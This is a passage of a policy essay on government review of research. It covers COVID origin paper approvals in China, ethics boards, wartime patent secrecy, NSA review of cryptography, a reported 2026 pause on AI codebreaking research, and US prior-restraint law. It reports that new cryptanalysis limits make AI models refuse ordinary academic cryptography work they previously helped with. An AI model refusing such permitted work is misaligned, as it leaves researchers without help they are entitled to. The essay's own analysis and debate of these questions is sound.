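### China's approval of papers on the origin of COVID-19

In April 2020 CNN reported on notices that two Chinese universities had posted online and then removed. Under the rules in Fudan University's notice, a paper on the origin of the COVID-19 virus had to pass the university's academic committee, then the education ministry, and then a task force under China's cabinet before it could go to a journal. Other papers on COVID-19 needed only the university's approval, and its committee was to consider their academic value and whether the time was right to publish.

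Checking academic value is ordinary quality control, and there was a good case for it in early 2020, when researchers around the world were rushing out weak papers. But if quality had been the main concern, papers on treatments would have had the strictest checks, because doctors might act on a bad one immediately. The cabinet's task force instead checked papers on the origin of the virus, the subject most likely to embarrass the government. Its officials were also not obviously better than specialists at judging whether a genetic analysis was sound.

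In December 2020 the Associated Press reported on leaked documents showing that the task force controlled publication of research on the virus under orders from President Xi Jinping. The documents don't show how many papers it stopped or changed. The review probably did the most harm through its timing, since the origin of an outbreak gets harder to trace as samples disappear and memories fade.

### How ethics boards came to review interviews

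Ethics boards for research on people began as a response to abuses. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The researchers published results in medical journals for decades, and peer review didn't stop them. After a journalist exposed the study in 1972, Congress passed a law requiring institutions that receive federal research money to have boards that approve studies on people before they start.

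These boards later began reviewing much less dangerous research. The historian Zachary Schrag describes in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) how officials and universities applied rules designed for medical experiments to interviews, surveys and oral history. Officials had defined research so broadly that a historian's conversation with a retired politician could count. Universities also had good reason to interpret the rules strictly, even for questionnaires, because they could lose a lot of money over one mistake. In 2001 federal officials halted nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study.

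Boards can disagree widely about the same study, as Lee Green and colleagues (2006) found when they submitted one to 43 of them. The study, which posed little risk to patients, was designed to observe how clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs followed medical guidelines. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the team's staff spent about 4,700 hours on the process.

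This was a single study, and a project at one university would have needed only one approval. But a systematic review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) also found wide variation between boards, and little research on how well they protect people. That protection is hard to measure because boards can't count the injuries they prevented.

Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia University, went further and called the boards censors. In *The New Censorship* (2005) he compared them to the officials who once licensed printing in England, because researchers must get permission before asking questions and gathering what they will publish. He argued that the government was using universities to impose a kind of licensing that the US Constitution forbids. He also thought people died because the boards delayed or prevented useful medical research.

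Defenders of the boards, such as the law professor James Weinstein, reply that the boards mostly regulate what researchers do to people, not what researchers say. A scientist who injects a volunteer with a drug can't escape regulation by planning to write about it. This argument is convincing for drug trials but weaker for interviews, where the researcher only talks. A board that tries to protect people from embarrassment may also protect an official from questions about misconduct.

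The history of ethics boards supports the claim that review tends to expand, but also shows that governments can reverse this. After decades of complaints from historians, revised federal rules that took full effect in 2019 excluded oral history, journalism and biography, and exempted more surveys and interviews from review.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied the effects of the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War. The office, which still has the power to issue such orders, applied them to more than 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the examination of the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad. Officials used the orders most heavily in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them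 at the end of the war.

Because the orders ended together, Gross could track the inventions after they became public. He used citations in later patents to compare how much other inventors had built on these inventions and on others in similar fields that had not been secret. He found that the orders appeared to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But they also reduced and delayed later invention and made it harder for companies to turn the inventions into products.

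Officials didn't choose inventions at random, so the comparison is imperfect. Gross's figures understate how much later invention secrecy prevented if officials picked the most important inventions, which others would normally have built on more, and overstate it if they picked weapons with few civilian uses. The figures also don't show whether the lost inventions were worth more than the military advantage. Given what Germany and Japan might have done with better radar, many of the orders were probably justified.

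### Which lessons carry over to AI

Reviewing a project before it starts is harder in AI than in biology. Someone who wants to alter a dangerous virus needs samples, a secure laboratory and usually a grant, so officials have several chances to ask questions. An AI researcher can often go from an idea to a result on rented computers in a week, using no material that anyone inspects. The companies that do much of the most advanced work also don't depend on federal grants, so the threat of losing one would have little effect on them.

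The 2026 biology policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. This is sensible in biology because a design is harmless until someone builds it, and officials can add checks at that stage. For example, according to Harvard Medical School's list, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that meet a new national screening policy from July 2027. But an AI-written program that breaks into computers needs no laboratory, so officials have no later stage at which to check it.

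Lists of dangerous topics will also go out of date faster in AI than in biology. Hagendorff argued in 2019 that nobody can permanently settle which knowledge should be off limits, because the danger depends on social conditions. The biologists' list of 15 agents lasted 12 years. A list of dangerous AI methods from 2019 would have emphasized fake text and fake faces, and would have helped little with AI agents that attack company networks. But when officials replaced a list with a broad description of harm, tuberculosis grants were suspended. Reviewers would avoid both problems if they updated a list every few months and removed entries that are no longer dangerous.

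*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews what AI companies could learn from other fields' practices. It points out that a company can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one, and suggests that this may be a reason to lean towards withholding when the risks are very uncertain. This is a good argument if publication could lead to a catastrophe, but withholding can also do irreversible harm. NIH can restart a tuberculosis project, but it can't give patients back the year they waited for a better drug. Inventors who lost time because of wartime secrecy didn't get it back either.

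Wasil and colleagues also propose that companies store unpublished findings in private, time-stamped repositories. This could reduce one drawback of delay by letting researchers prove later that they made a discovery first. It wouldn't help outsiders who need the finding now. An AI company would have to give them controlled access, of the kind that the flu board asked for in 2012 and that researchers arranged for the data from a 2025 study of AI-designed toxic proteins. A company that sets this up before it has a dangerous paper won't have to choose, as the flu journals did, between publishing everything and withholding details from health officials.

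## What does the dispute over AI research on codebreaking show?

Thirty years before the flu papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked American academics to let it read their work on cryptography before they published it. The agency breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, so it has reason to worry about both new attacks and new ciphers. In December 2026 the agency was reportedly considering much stricter rules for AI companies, whose models had begun to find weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet.

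### The voluntary review of 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious cryptography in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met send each other secret messages. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system that is still in wide use.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, and warned that its members could break arms-export rules by publishing papers on cryptography. The agency said Meyer had acted alone, and a Senate committee accepted this, but universities still took the threat seriously. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

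The next year the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented. The government withdrew the order within a few months, after the university protested. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then argued in public that open research could help foreign governments improve their codes and expose weaknesses in American ones, and he asked academics to help find a compromise.

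The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold parts and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. Authors who disagreed could ask an advisory committee for an opinion, but all authors would remain free to publish whatever they liked.

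Davida argued in a dissent that businesses and citizens needed good cryptography to protect the data they were starting to keep on computers, and that restraints would slow its development. Cryptography also overlaps with much of mathematics and computer science, so the NSA's reviewers would end up reading papers on many other subjects. Davida thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else, not by holding other researchers back.

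Authors sent the NSA only a modest number of papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes. This could mean that the reviewers were restrained, or that people with sensitive results didn't send them in. The scheme never became compulsory, and it faded as the field grew. Cryptographers started an annual conference in 1981 and an international association soon afterwards, and neither required authors to submit their papers to the NSA for review.

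In 1989, the NSA could do little about a paper that was already circulating. Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented, was by then at Xerox and had designed two new ciphers. Xerox decided not to publish the paper describing them after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, got hold of a copy and posted it online.

### A secret that strengthened a public standard

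The NSA's secrecy sometimes protected the public. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher IBM designed with advice from the agency. DES scrambles data using fixed tables of numbers, and neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how they had chosen them. Many academics suspected a hidden weakness.

In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the outputs that occur more often than they would by chance. These patterns gradually reveal the key. The method broke several ciphers but was impractical against DES. Biham and Shamir also found that small changes to DES's tables would have made it much weaker.

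Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. His team knew about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful technique that worked against many ciphers. For about 16 years, DES users benefited from knowledge that only a few people had.

Designers outside that small group had no such protection. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that proved very weak against differential cryptanalysis. The secrecy also made it hard to tell when the NSA was helping. The agency had pushed IBM to accept a shorter key for DES, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The agency had strengthened one part of the standard and weakened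 another, but outsiders at the time could judge only the weakening, because the key length was public.

### Two sets of findings in late 2026

The dispute of 2026 involves two sets of findings. The first concerns lattice cryptography, which is based on regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Such a grid is easy to describe, but it is very hard to find, for example, the grid point nearest to a given spot. NIST chose lattice methods for its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. These standards run on ordinary computers but are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

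Anthropic used Claude to find a new attack on some lattice problems and shared it privately with several cryptographers in November, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) adds that researchers discussed the work at a closed meeting at MIT. Anthropic published the work on 30 November.

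The second set of findings is still secret. On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use. Soghoian notes that eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The two companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

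By then, newspapers were reporting that the research had stopped. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of codebreaking, and a later story in the New York Times said the NSA had requested a pause from both that company and Anthropic. The Financial Times added that the agency wanted any further work confined to small teams that cooperated with it, according to Grubbs.

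On 6 December Reuters reported that Google had paused too, and that the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, lists three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far commercial users could go in finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
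- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. On 9 December Okeke still described them as proposals.

They would go much further than the 1981 scheme, which covered finished manuscripts and left the decision to the authors. A clearance rule would determine who could do the research. According to one of Reuters' sources, the government could classify the work of some cryptographers from other countries and then bar them from reading it. The agency also has fewer people to persuade now. In 1981 it needed the cooperation of academics at many universities, but in 2026 a request to three companies was reportedly enough to stop most of the work with the strongest American models.

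Much of this account depends on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, on the record |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods | Both companies, on the record |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the NSA's request | Two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters |
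| Anthropic's pause began in October | One of those two sources |
| The NSA is weighing clearances, limits on users and a first look | The same two sources |
| The withheld weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography | Unnamed sources who spoke to the New York Times |
| Private talks began in the summer, and officials fear that China could steal the work | An Axios report that names no sources |

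In the Axios report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, an important difference from the Reuters story. He also writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it, calling it smart, proactive thinking. If his account is right, the government already conducts a kind of review that outsiders can't examine, whatever happens to the NSA's new proposals.

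### Who could check the findings, and who could use them

Outside experts could assess the lattice findings within a day of publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on possible breaks in encryption, concluded that Anthropic's attack would take more computation than attacks already known against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Goldwasser (2026) similarly writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack works only on certain lattices with extra structure and would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use.

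Their judgement was useful even to people who trusted the mathematics. As Knodel points out, a computer-checked proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining what the theorem means for a bank. A company that designs products around lattices can now read the papers and decide whether to use larger keys or a less structured lattice.

Only a small group of people can do the same for the withheld findings, so the public has to take the word of two companies that sell AI and an agency that breaks codes. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected standards completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

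Defenders can still act without knowing the details of the weakness, because the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and an organization that switches to them will be safer whatever the weakness turns out to be. But it can't tell what to replace first. Suppose a bank uses elliptic-curve cryptography for its app and RSA for its internal network, and has enough engineers to replace only one this year. If the bank knew which algorithm was affected, it could replace that one first.

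There is a good reason not to name the weak method: the name tells other researchers where to look. But the name stayed secret for less than a week, compared with about two months for Google's withheld quantum circuits. On 7 December the New York Times reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, explains that this method protects web browsing, messaging, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. If the newspaper's sources are right, attackers now know where to look, while defenders still lack the official confirmation that would justify the expense of moving those systems first.

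Rumours caused trouble in both cases. *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough on 26 November, before Anthropic had published anything. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes a weekend of speculation on social media. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt it had to say that it knew of no evidence for one popular rumour that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA.

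Even the attempt to provide calm advice made things worse. When Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, introduced the new review group in a post, many readers took it as a hint that encryption had been broken. The group's 21 members served in a personal capacity, and its website promised a statement that had not yet appeared. Weis then had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the post was not an announcement.

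Publication largely ended the worst fears about lattices, but withholding findings increased alarm. Johnson writes that the lack of details left an "information vacuum", which people filled with predictions that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Reuters reported that the announcement of 2 December caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin. The alarm did some good, because the announcement also prompted Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

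The companies could have reduced the alarm without revealing the attack. For example, they could have let a few members of the review group read the findings in confidence and publish a verdict on how serious they were. This could have led to a leak, but so could the arrangement they chose.

### The case for government control

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency said it was protecting AI companies from foreign spies who were targeting their technology and staff, so that the companies could work "at full speed with confidence". But DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography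 research. It could have done so and still believe that it was not slowing AI as a whole.

The protective aim is reasonable. A working attack on elliptic-curve cryptography would be among the most valuable things a spy could steal from an AI company, and the companies are responsible for their own security. VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the strongest models and respond if encryption unexpectedly fails.

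Publishing an attack can also do harm that defenders can't repair. According to Okeke, the NSA warns that foreign governments are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. A bank or a ministry that moves to post-quantum cryptography protects its future messages, but not the ones that spies have already copied. If most of those messages stop being sensitive after five years, keeping an attack secret for two years protects some of them for good. This is a stronger argument for secrecy than any that applies to an ordinary software flaw.

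Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer excerpt, in which Altman says that designers of new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may also work on older algorithms. Nobody can therefore allow defensive research while forbidding offensive research, because they are largely the same work. Someone has to decide where it takes place and "who sees what when", and Altman thinks the government should decide because encryption is so important to national security.

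That is hard to reconcile with the joint statement OpenAI had issued the day before. The statement defended the search for weaknesses as best practice and pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it, which Johnson reads as an argument against restricting them. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants the government to manage the research without stopping it. But Reuters' sources describe the work at the companies as being at a virtual standstill.

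Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wants Congress to set the rules. According to Grubbs, Smith suggested that perhaps only the government and its national laboratories should have certain dangerous AI abilities, such as codebreaking. He also argued that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. Albert Castellana, who runs a post-quantum cryptography company, told Okeke that AI companies have an obvious conflict of interest because they can profit from fear of their own technology.

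A public law would at least improve on private requests. Legislators would have to define the forbidden work, and researchers could object before the rules took effect. But Smith's proposal leaves out the NSA's conflict of interest. An agency that receives every new attack first can warn defenders, or it can use the attack against foreign targets and hope nobody else finds it. In the meantime, anyone running a system with the same weakness, including Americans, would be at risk.

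### How much time a pause can buy

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports letting the government decide but doubts that a pause can achieve much for long. He estimates that a pause gains between a few months and two years, depending on how far behind other laboratories are. People in the dispute disagree about that gap. The table applies their estimates to a weakness that an American laboratory found in October 2026. According to the New York Times' sources, Anthropic already knew about the elliptic-curve problem by then.

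| Who gives the estimate | How far rivals are behind | When they could find the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, citing others' estimates | 90 days | January 2027 |
| Eylam Milner, of the security firm Echo | 5 to 6 months | March or April 2027 |
| Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor | 6 to 9 months | April to July 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | About 12 months | October 2027 |

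Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. If Mowshowitz is right about the gap, they will be ready in time, but most other organizations won't be. NIST's plan discourages the older algorithms only after 2030 and bans them from federal systems after 2035. In the delay model's terms, the fix takes years and rediscovery takes months, so secrecy can protect systems for only the first part of the time they are vulnerable.

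These estimates compare the general ability of AI models, so a particular weakness could be found much earlier or much later than they imply. The New York Times' sources said that OpenAI reproduced the elliptic-curve finding in November, about a month after Anthropic is known to have had it, which suggests earlier. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of academic journals for 16 years, but few academics were looking for it, and none of them had AI.

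Withholding an attack that already exists keeps it from people who might use it, while a pause stops the companies from finding more attacks. A pause therefore leaves less to steal but also gives less warning, which Mowshowitz describes as the tradeoff for the time gained. Nobody will know in advance what is about to break, so it will be harder to persuade organizations to pay to replace it. Meanwhile the models keep improving at everything else, so laboratories that resumed the work later might find several weaknesses at once.

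A pause does little about the theft of a model either. Spies who stole a strong model could use it to look for attacks. Mowshowitz notes that the companies put far more effort into their models than they ever put into codebreaking, so a thief who took a model would still get most of what they wanted. But he thinks a pause is worth it if a break would be bad enough.

He expects that a foreign government with a working attack would use it quietly for spying, since it would gain little by wrecking the internet. The loss would then be smaller than many people feared in late November, but defenders might not notice the attack for years, and would have no warning unless their own researchers had kept looking.

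### The case for open research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and accepts that researchers should delay publishing an attack when defenders need time. But she objects to slowing the research itself. Users trust a cipher because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, so if fewer people try, users have less reason to trust it.

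Her argument is particularly strong for the post-quantum standards. Governments are telling everyone to adopt them as quickly as possible, and cryptographers have studied them for much less time than RSA. If they have a serious flaw, it would be far better to find it in 2027 than after the whole internet has switched. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence, but that interest doesn't explain why she would want more people to attack such products.

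The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, makes the same case with more attention to history. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that restrictions would leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that would have let government agencies hold spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually gave up the plan. If Blaze had needed a security clearance or the NSA's permission, people might have relied on a faulty device.

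In Castro's other example, the NSA had influenced a NIST standard for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. NIST withdrew the standard after leaks by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had secretly tried to undermine cryptography. The NSA's secret involvement had made the public less safe here, whereas its work on the tables in DES had made the public safer. People deciding whether to trust the NSA to see research first can cite either case.

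Neither example proves that every attack should be public. Blaze showed that a proposed system was flawed before many people depended on it, while the withheld findings of 2026 concern systems that billions of people use. Goldwasser's distinction is more useful here than Castro's history because it allows a dangerous result to be kept secret without reducing the number of people who look for such results.

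Christopher Soghoian, the security expert who wrote about NIST's silence, thinks restrictions will fail in any case. He told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some kinds of mathematics for decades. Both are partly right, since the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of public view for a long time, but IBM had also found it and academics eventually did too.

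### Limits on using AI models for cryptography

Anthropic restricted its customers without waiting for the NSA's rules. The limits it introduced on 8 December apply to Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its usage policy now forbids customers to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography", even if the cryptography is old and due for replacement. It also forbids them to develop new ways of solving the mathematical problems that such cryptography depends on. The policy makes no exception for security professionals the company has vetted.

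Customers may still add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptographic code, replace outdated settings and work on quantum algorithms unrelated to cryptography. Okeke reports that blocked requests will soon carry the label "cryptanalysis", and that users of the company's programming tool can report mistakes. In this respect the new limits are better than the hidden ones on Fable 5 in June. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards would hinder some cryptographers and mathematicians, and said the company was working to reduce false alarms.

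Anthropic expects the limits to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or 6 in every 100,000. The effect on cryptographers could still be large, because very few people use Claude for research on cryptography. If they accounted for 10 in every 100,000 sessions, and all the affected sessions were theirs, the limits could disrupt almost 60% of their sessions without exceeding the company's estimate. It would be more useful to know what share of cryptographers' requests Claude refuses, and what share of those refusals are mistakes.

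The rules also cover attacks on post-quantum algorithms. An academic who wanted to build on Anthropic's lattice papers by looking for a better attack could no longer use Claude, even though the company's own researchers used it to write those papers. So the limits reduce scrutiny of the standards that the company is urging everyone to adopt. Anthropic could avoid this by giving vetted academics access for work on those standards if they agree to report any serious weakness privately first.

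Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad limits would be a disaster. His colleagues have told him that AI models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He expects repair work to suffer first, because engineers need to understand an attack, find the affected systems and design replacements, and AI could help with all three.

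In the longer term, Grubbs worries more about who will be left in the field. He suspects companies such as Google and Oracle will negotiate exceptions, while startups and independent researchers won't be able to. Some academics would move to Europe, and others would join AI companies and do research they can't publish. Talented students from abroad would study elsewhere. Grubbs fears that the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot", meaning that it could get the control over independent research it has sought since the 1970s, with AI safety as the justification.

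Most of this is prediction, and the evidence for it is still anecdotal. Nobody has shown that the NSA is using safety as a pretext, and Anthropic's limits would make sense even if the agency had never asked for anything. But Grubbs doesn't need to prove bad faith, because if all the leading AI companies adopted similar limits for any reason, independent cryptographers would lose a tool that could soon be essential to their work.

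Academics could still publish whatever they discovered without Anthropic's model, as they could under the 1981 scheme, and they could use models that anyone can download. If those models are good enough for codebreaking, Anthropic's limits won't stop a determined attacker for long. If they aren't, the limits will hold back both attackers and academics until the downloadable models catch up.

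## What does the law let a government stop?

A US agency that wanted to ban an AI paper would have to persuade a court, and would probably fail. It has easier ways to prevent publication, most of which depend on something the author has accepted or applied for, such as a grant, a patent or a security clearance. In the codebreaking dispute, the NSA appears to have relied on requests. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) notes that the agency's legal authority to impose restrictions is unclear.

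### Why courts distrust bans in advance

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts treat it as the most suspect limit on First Amendment freedoms of speech and the press. If the government prosecutes an author after publication, it has to prove its case at a trial, and everyone can read the work and argue about whether it did harm. A judge who bans a paper in advance has to guess at the harm, and the public never learns what the paper said. Courts can also usually punish someone for defying an injunction, even if it turns out to be unconstitutional.

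In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that a judge had used to shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper. The Court allowed for exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and lost six to three. The justices wrote separate opinions and did not agree on a single test. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

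Few AI papers could meet that test, because someone has to read the method, get it working and choose a victim before any damage occurs. A cheap, complete attack on the encryption that banks use might come close. A paper that slightly raised the chance of an epidemic would not, even though the harm could be far greater. Under the blocking rule given earlier, a reviewer could stop a paper with a 1% chance of being dangerous if the danger were large enough, but Stewart's "surely" requires a probability close to 100%, however large the danger.

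Courts have a good reason to be stricter than the blocking rule. Officials can nearly always describe a catastrophe that publication might cause, so they would win almost every case if a terrible enough catastrophe could justify a ban no matter how unlikely it was.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a federal judge banned a technical article because of a small chance that it would cause enormous harm. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics, had used encyclopedias, interviews and tours of weapons plants to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The editors asked the Department of Energy, which is responsible for building the weapons, to check a draft for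 accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and in March the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats all information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted unless the government has released it. This includes a design that someone works out at home from library books, so critics call such information "born secret". The act also lets the government ask a court for an injunction. The government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

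Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. His comparison of the two possible mistakes follows the blocking rule with a very large H. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, in which case "our right to life is extinguished" and the right to publish would be worthless.

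The case for secrecy weakened while the magazine appealed. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory told the court that the main ideas were already public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland was at least partly right. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, then included much of the same material in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day.

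The appeals court therefore never ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would have upheld the injunction or the "born secret" rule. In the delay model's terms, rediscovery took about six months, by a person with no clearance or laboratory.

The Atomic Energy Act still applies whether a person or an AI model works out the design. But no similar statute covers attacks on encryption or ways to alter a virus, so a government that tried to ban an AI paper on either subject would start with a weaker case than the government had in 1979.

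### What a licensing system must include

Governments can also require people to get permission before they publish, as Maryland once did for films. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because a cinema that disagreed with the censors had to go to court itself and might wait a long time for an answer. The Court required three safeguards:

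1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Any restraint before the court decides must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Justice William Brennan wrote that "the censor's business is to censor", so a censorship board is likely to care less about free speech than a court would. In 1971, in a case about photographs that customs officers had seized as obscene, the Supreme Court interpreted the law to give the government 14 days to start proceedings and 60 days to finish them.

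Those deadlines would be hard to meet for a technical paper. A judge can watch a film in an evening, but would need expert help to decide whether an attack on a cipher works and who could use it. The few qualified experts might work for the agency that wants the ban or the company that wants to publish. This is a reason to find independent experts in advance, since an author who waits a year for a ruling has lost much of what the safeguards protect.

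### Is code speech?

The Freedman safeguards became important to computer scientists in the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and officials told him he would need an arms-export licence. In another case, officials let an engineer named Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

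Bernstein sued, and a federal judge agreed that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling two to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules failed the Freedman test because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court to check them. The panel did not decide whether object code, the version a machine runs, is also protected.

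Bernstein's victory set no lasting precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him. In other cases, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2001 that code is speech. But the Second Circuit still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not what it expressed.

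None of these cases involved model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody writes them line by line or reads them to learn an idea. A lawyer could reply that researchers study and share weights to learn how models work. But under the Second Circuit's approach, a government could argue that it only wants to control what the weights do when someone runs them. A paper that describes a method in English and equations has the strongest protection, source code has somewhat less, and downloadable weights probably have the least.

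### Classification, patents and export controls

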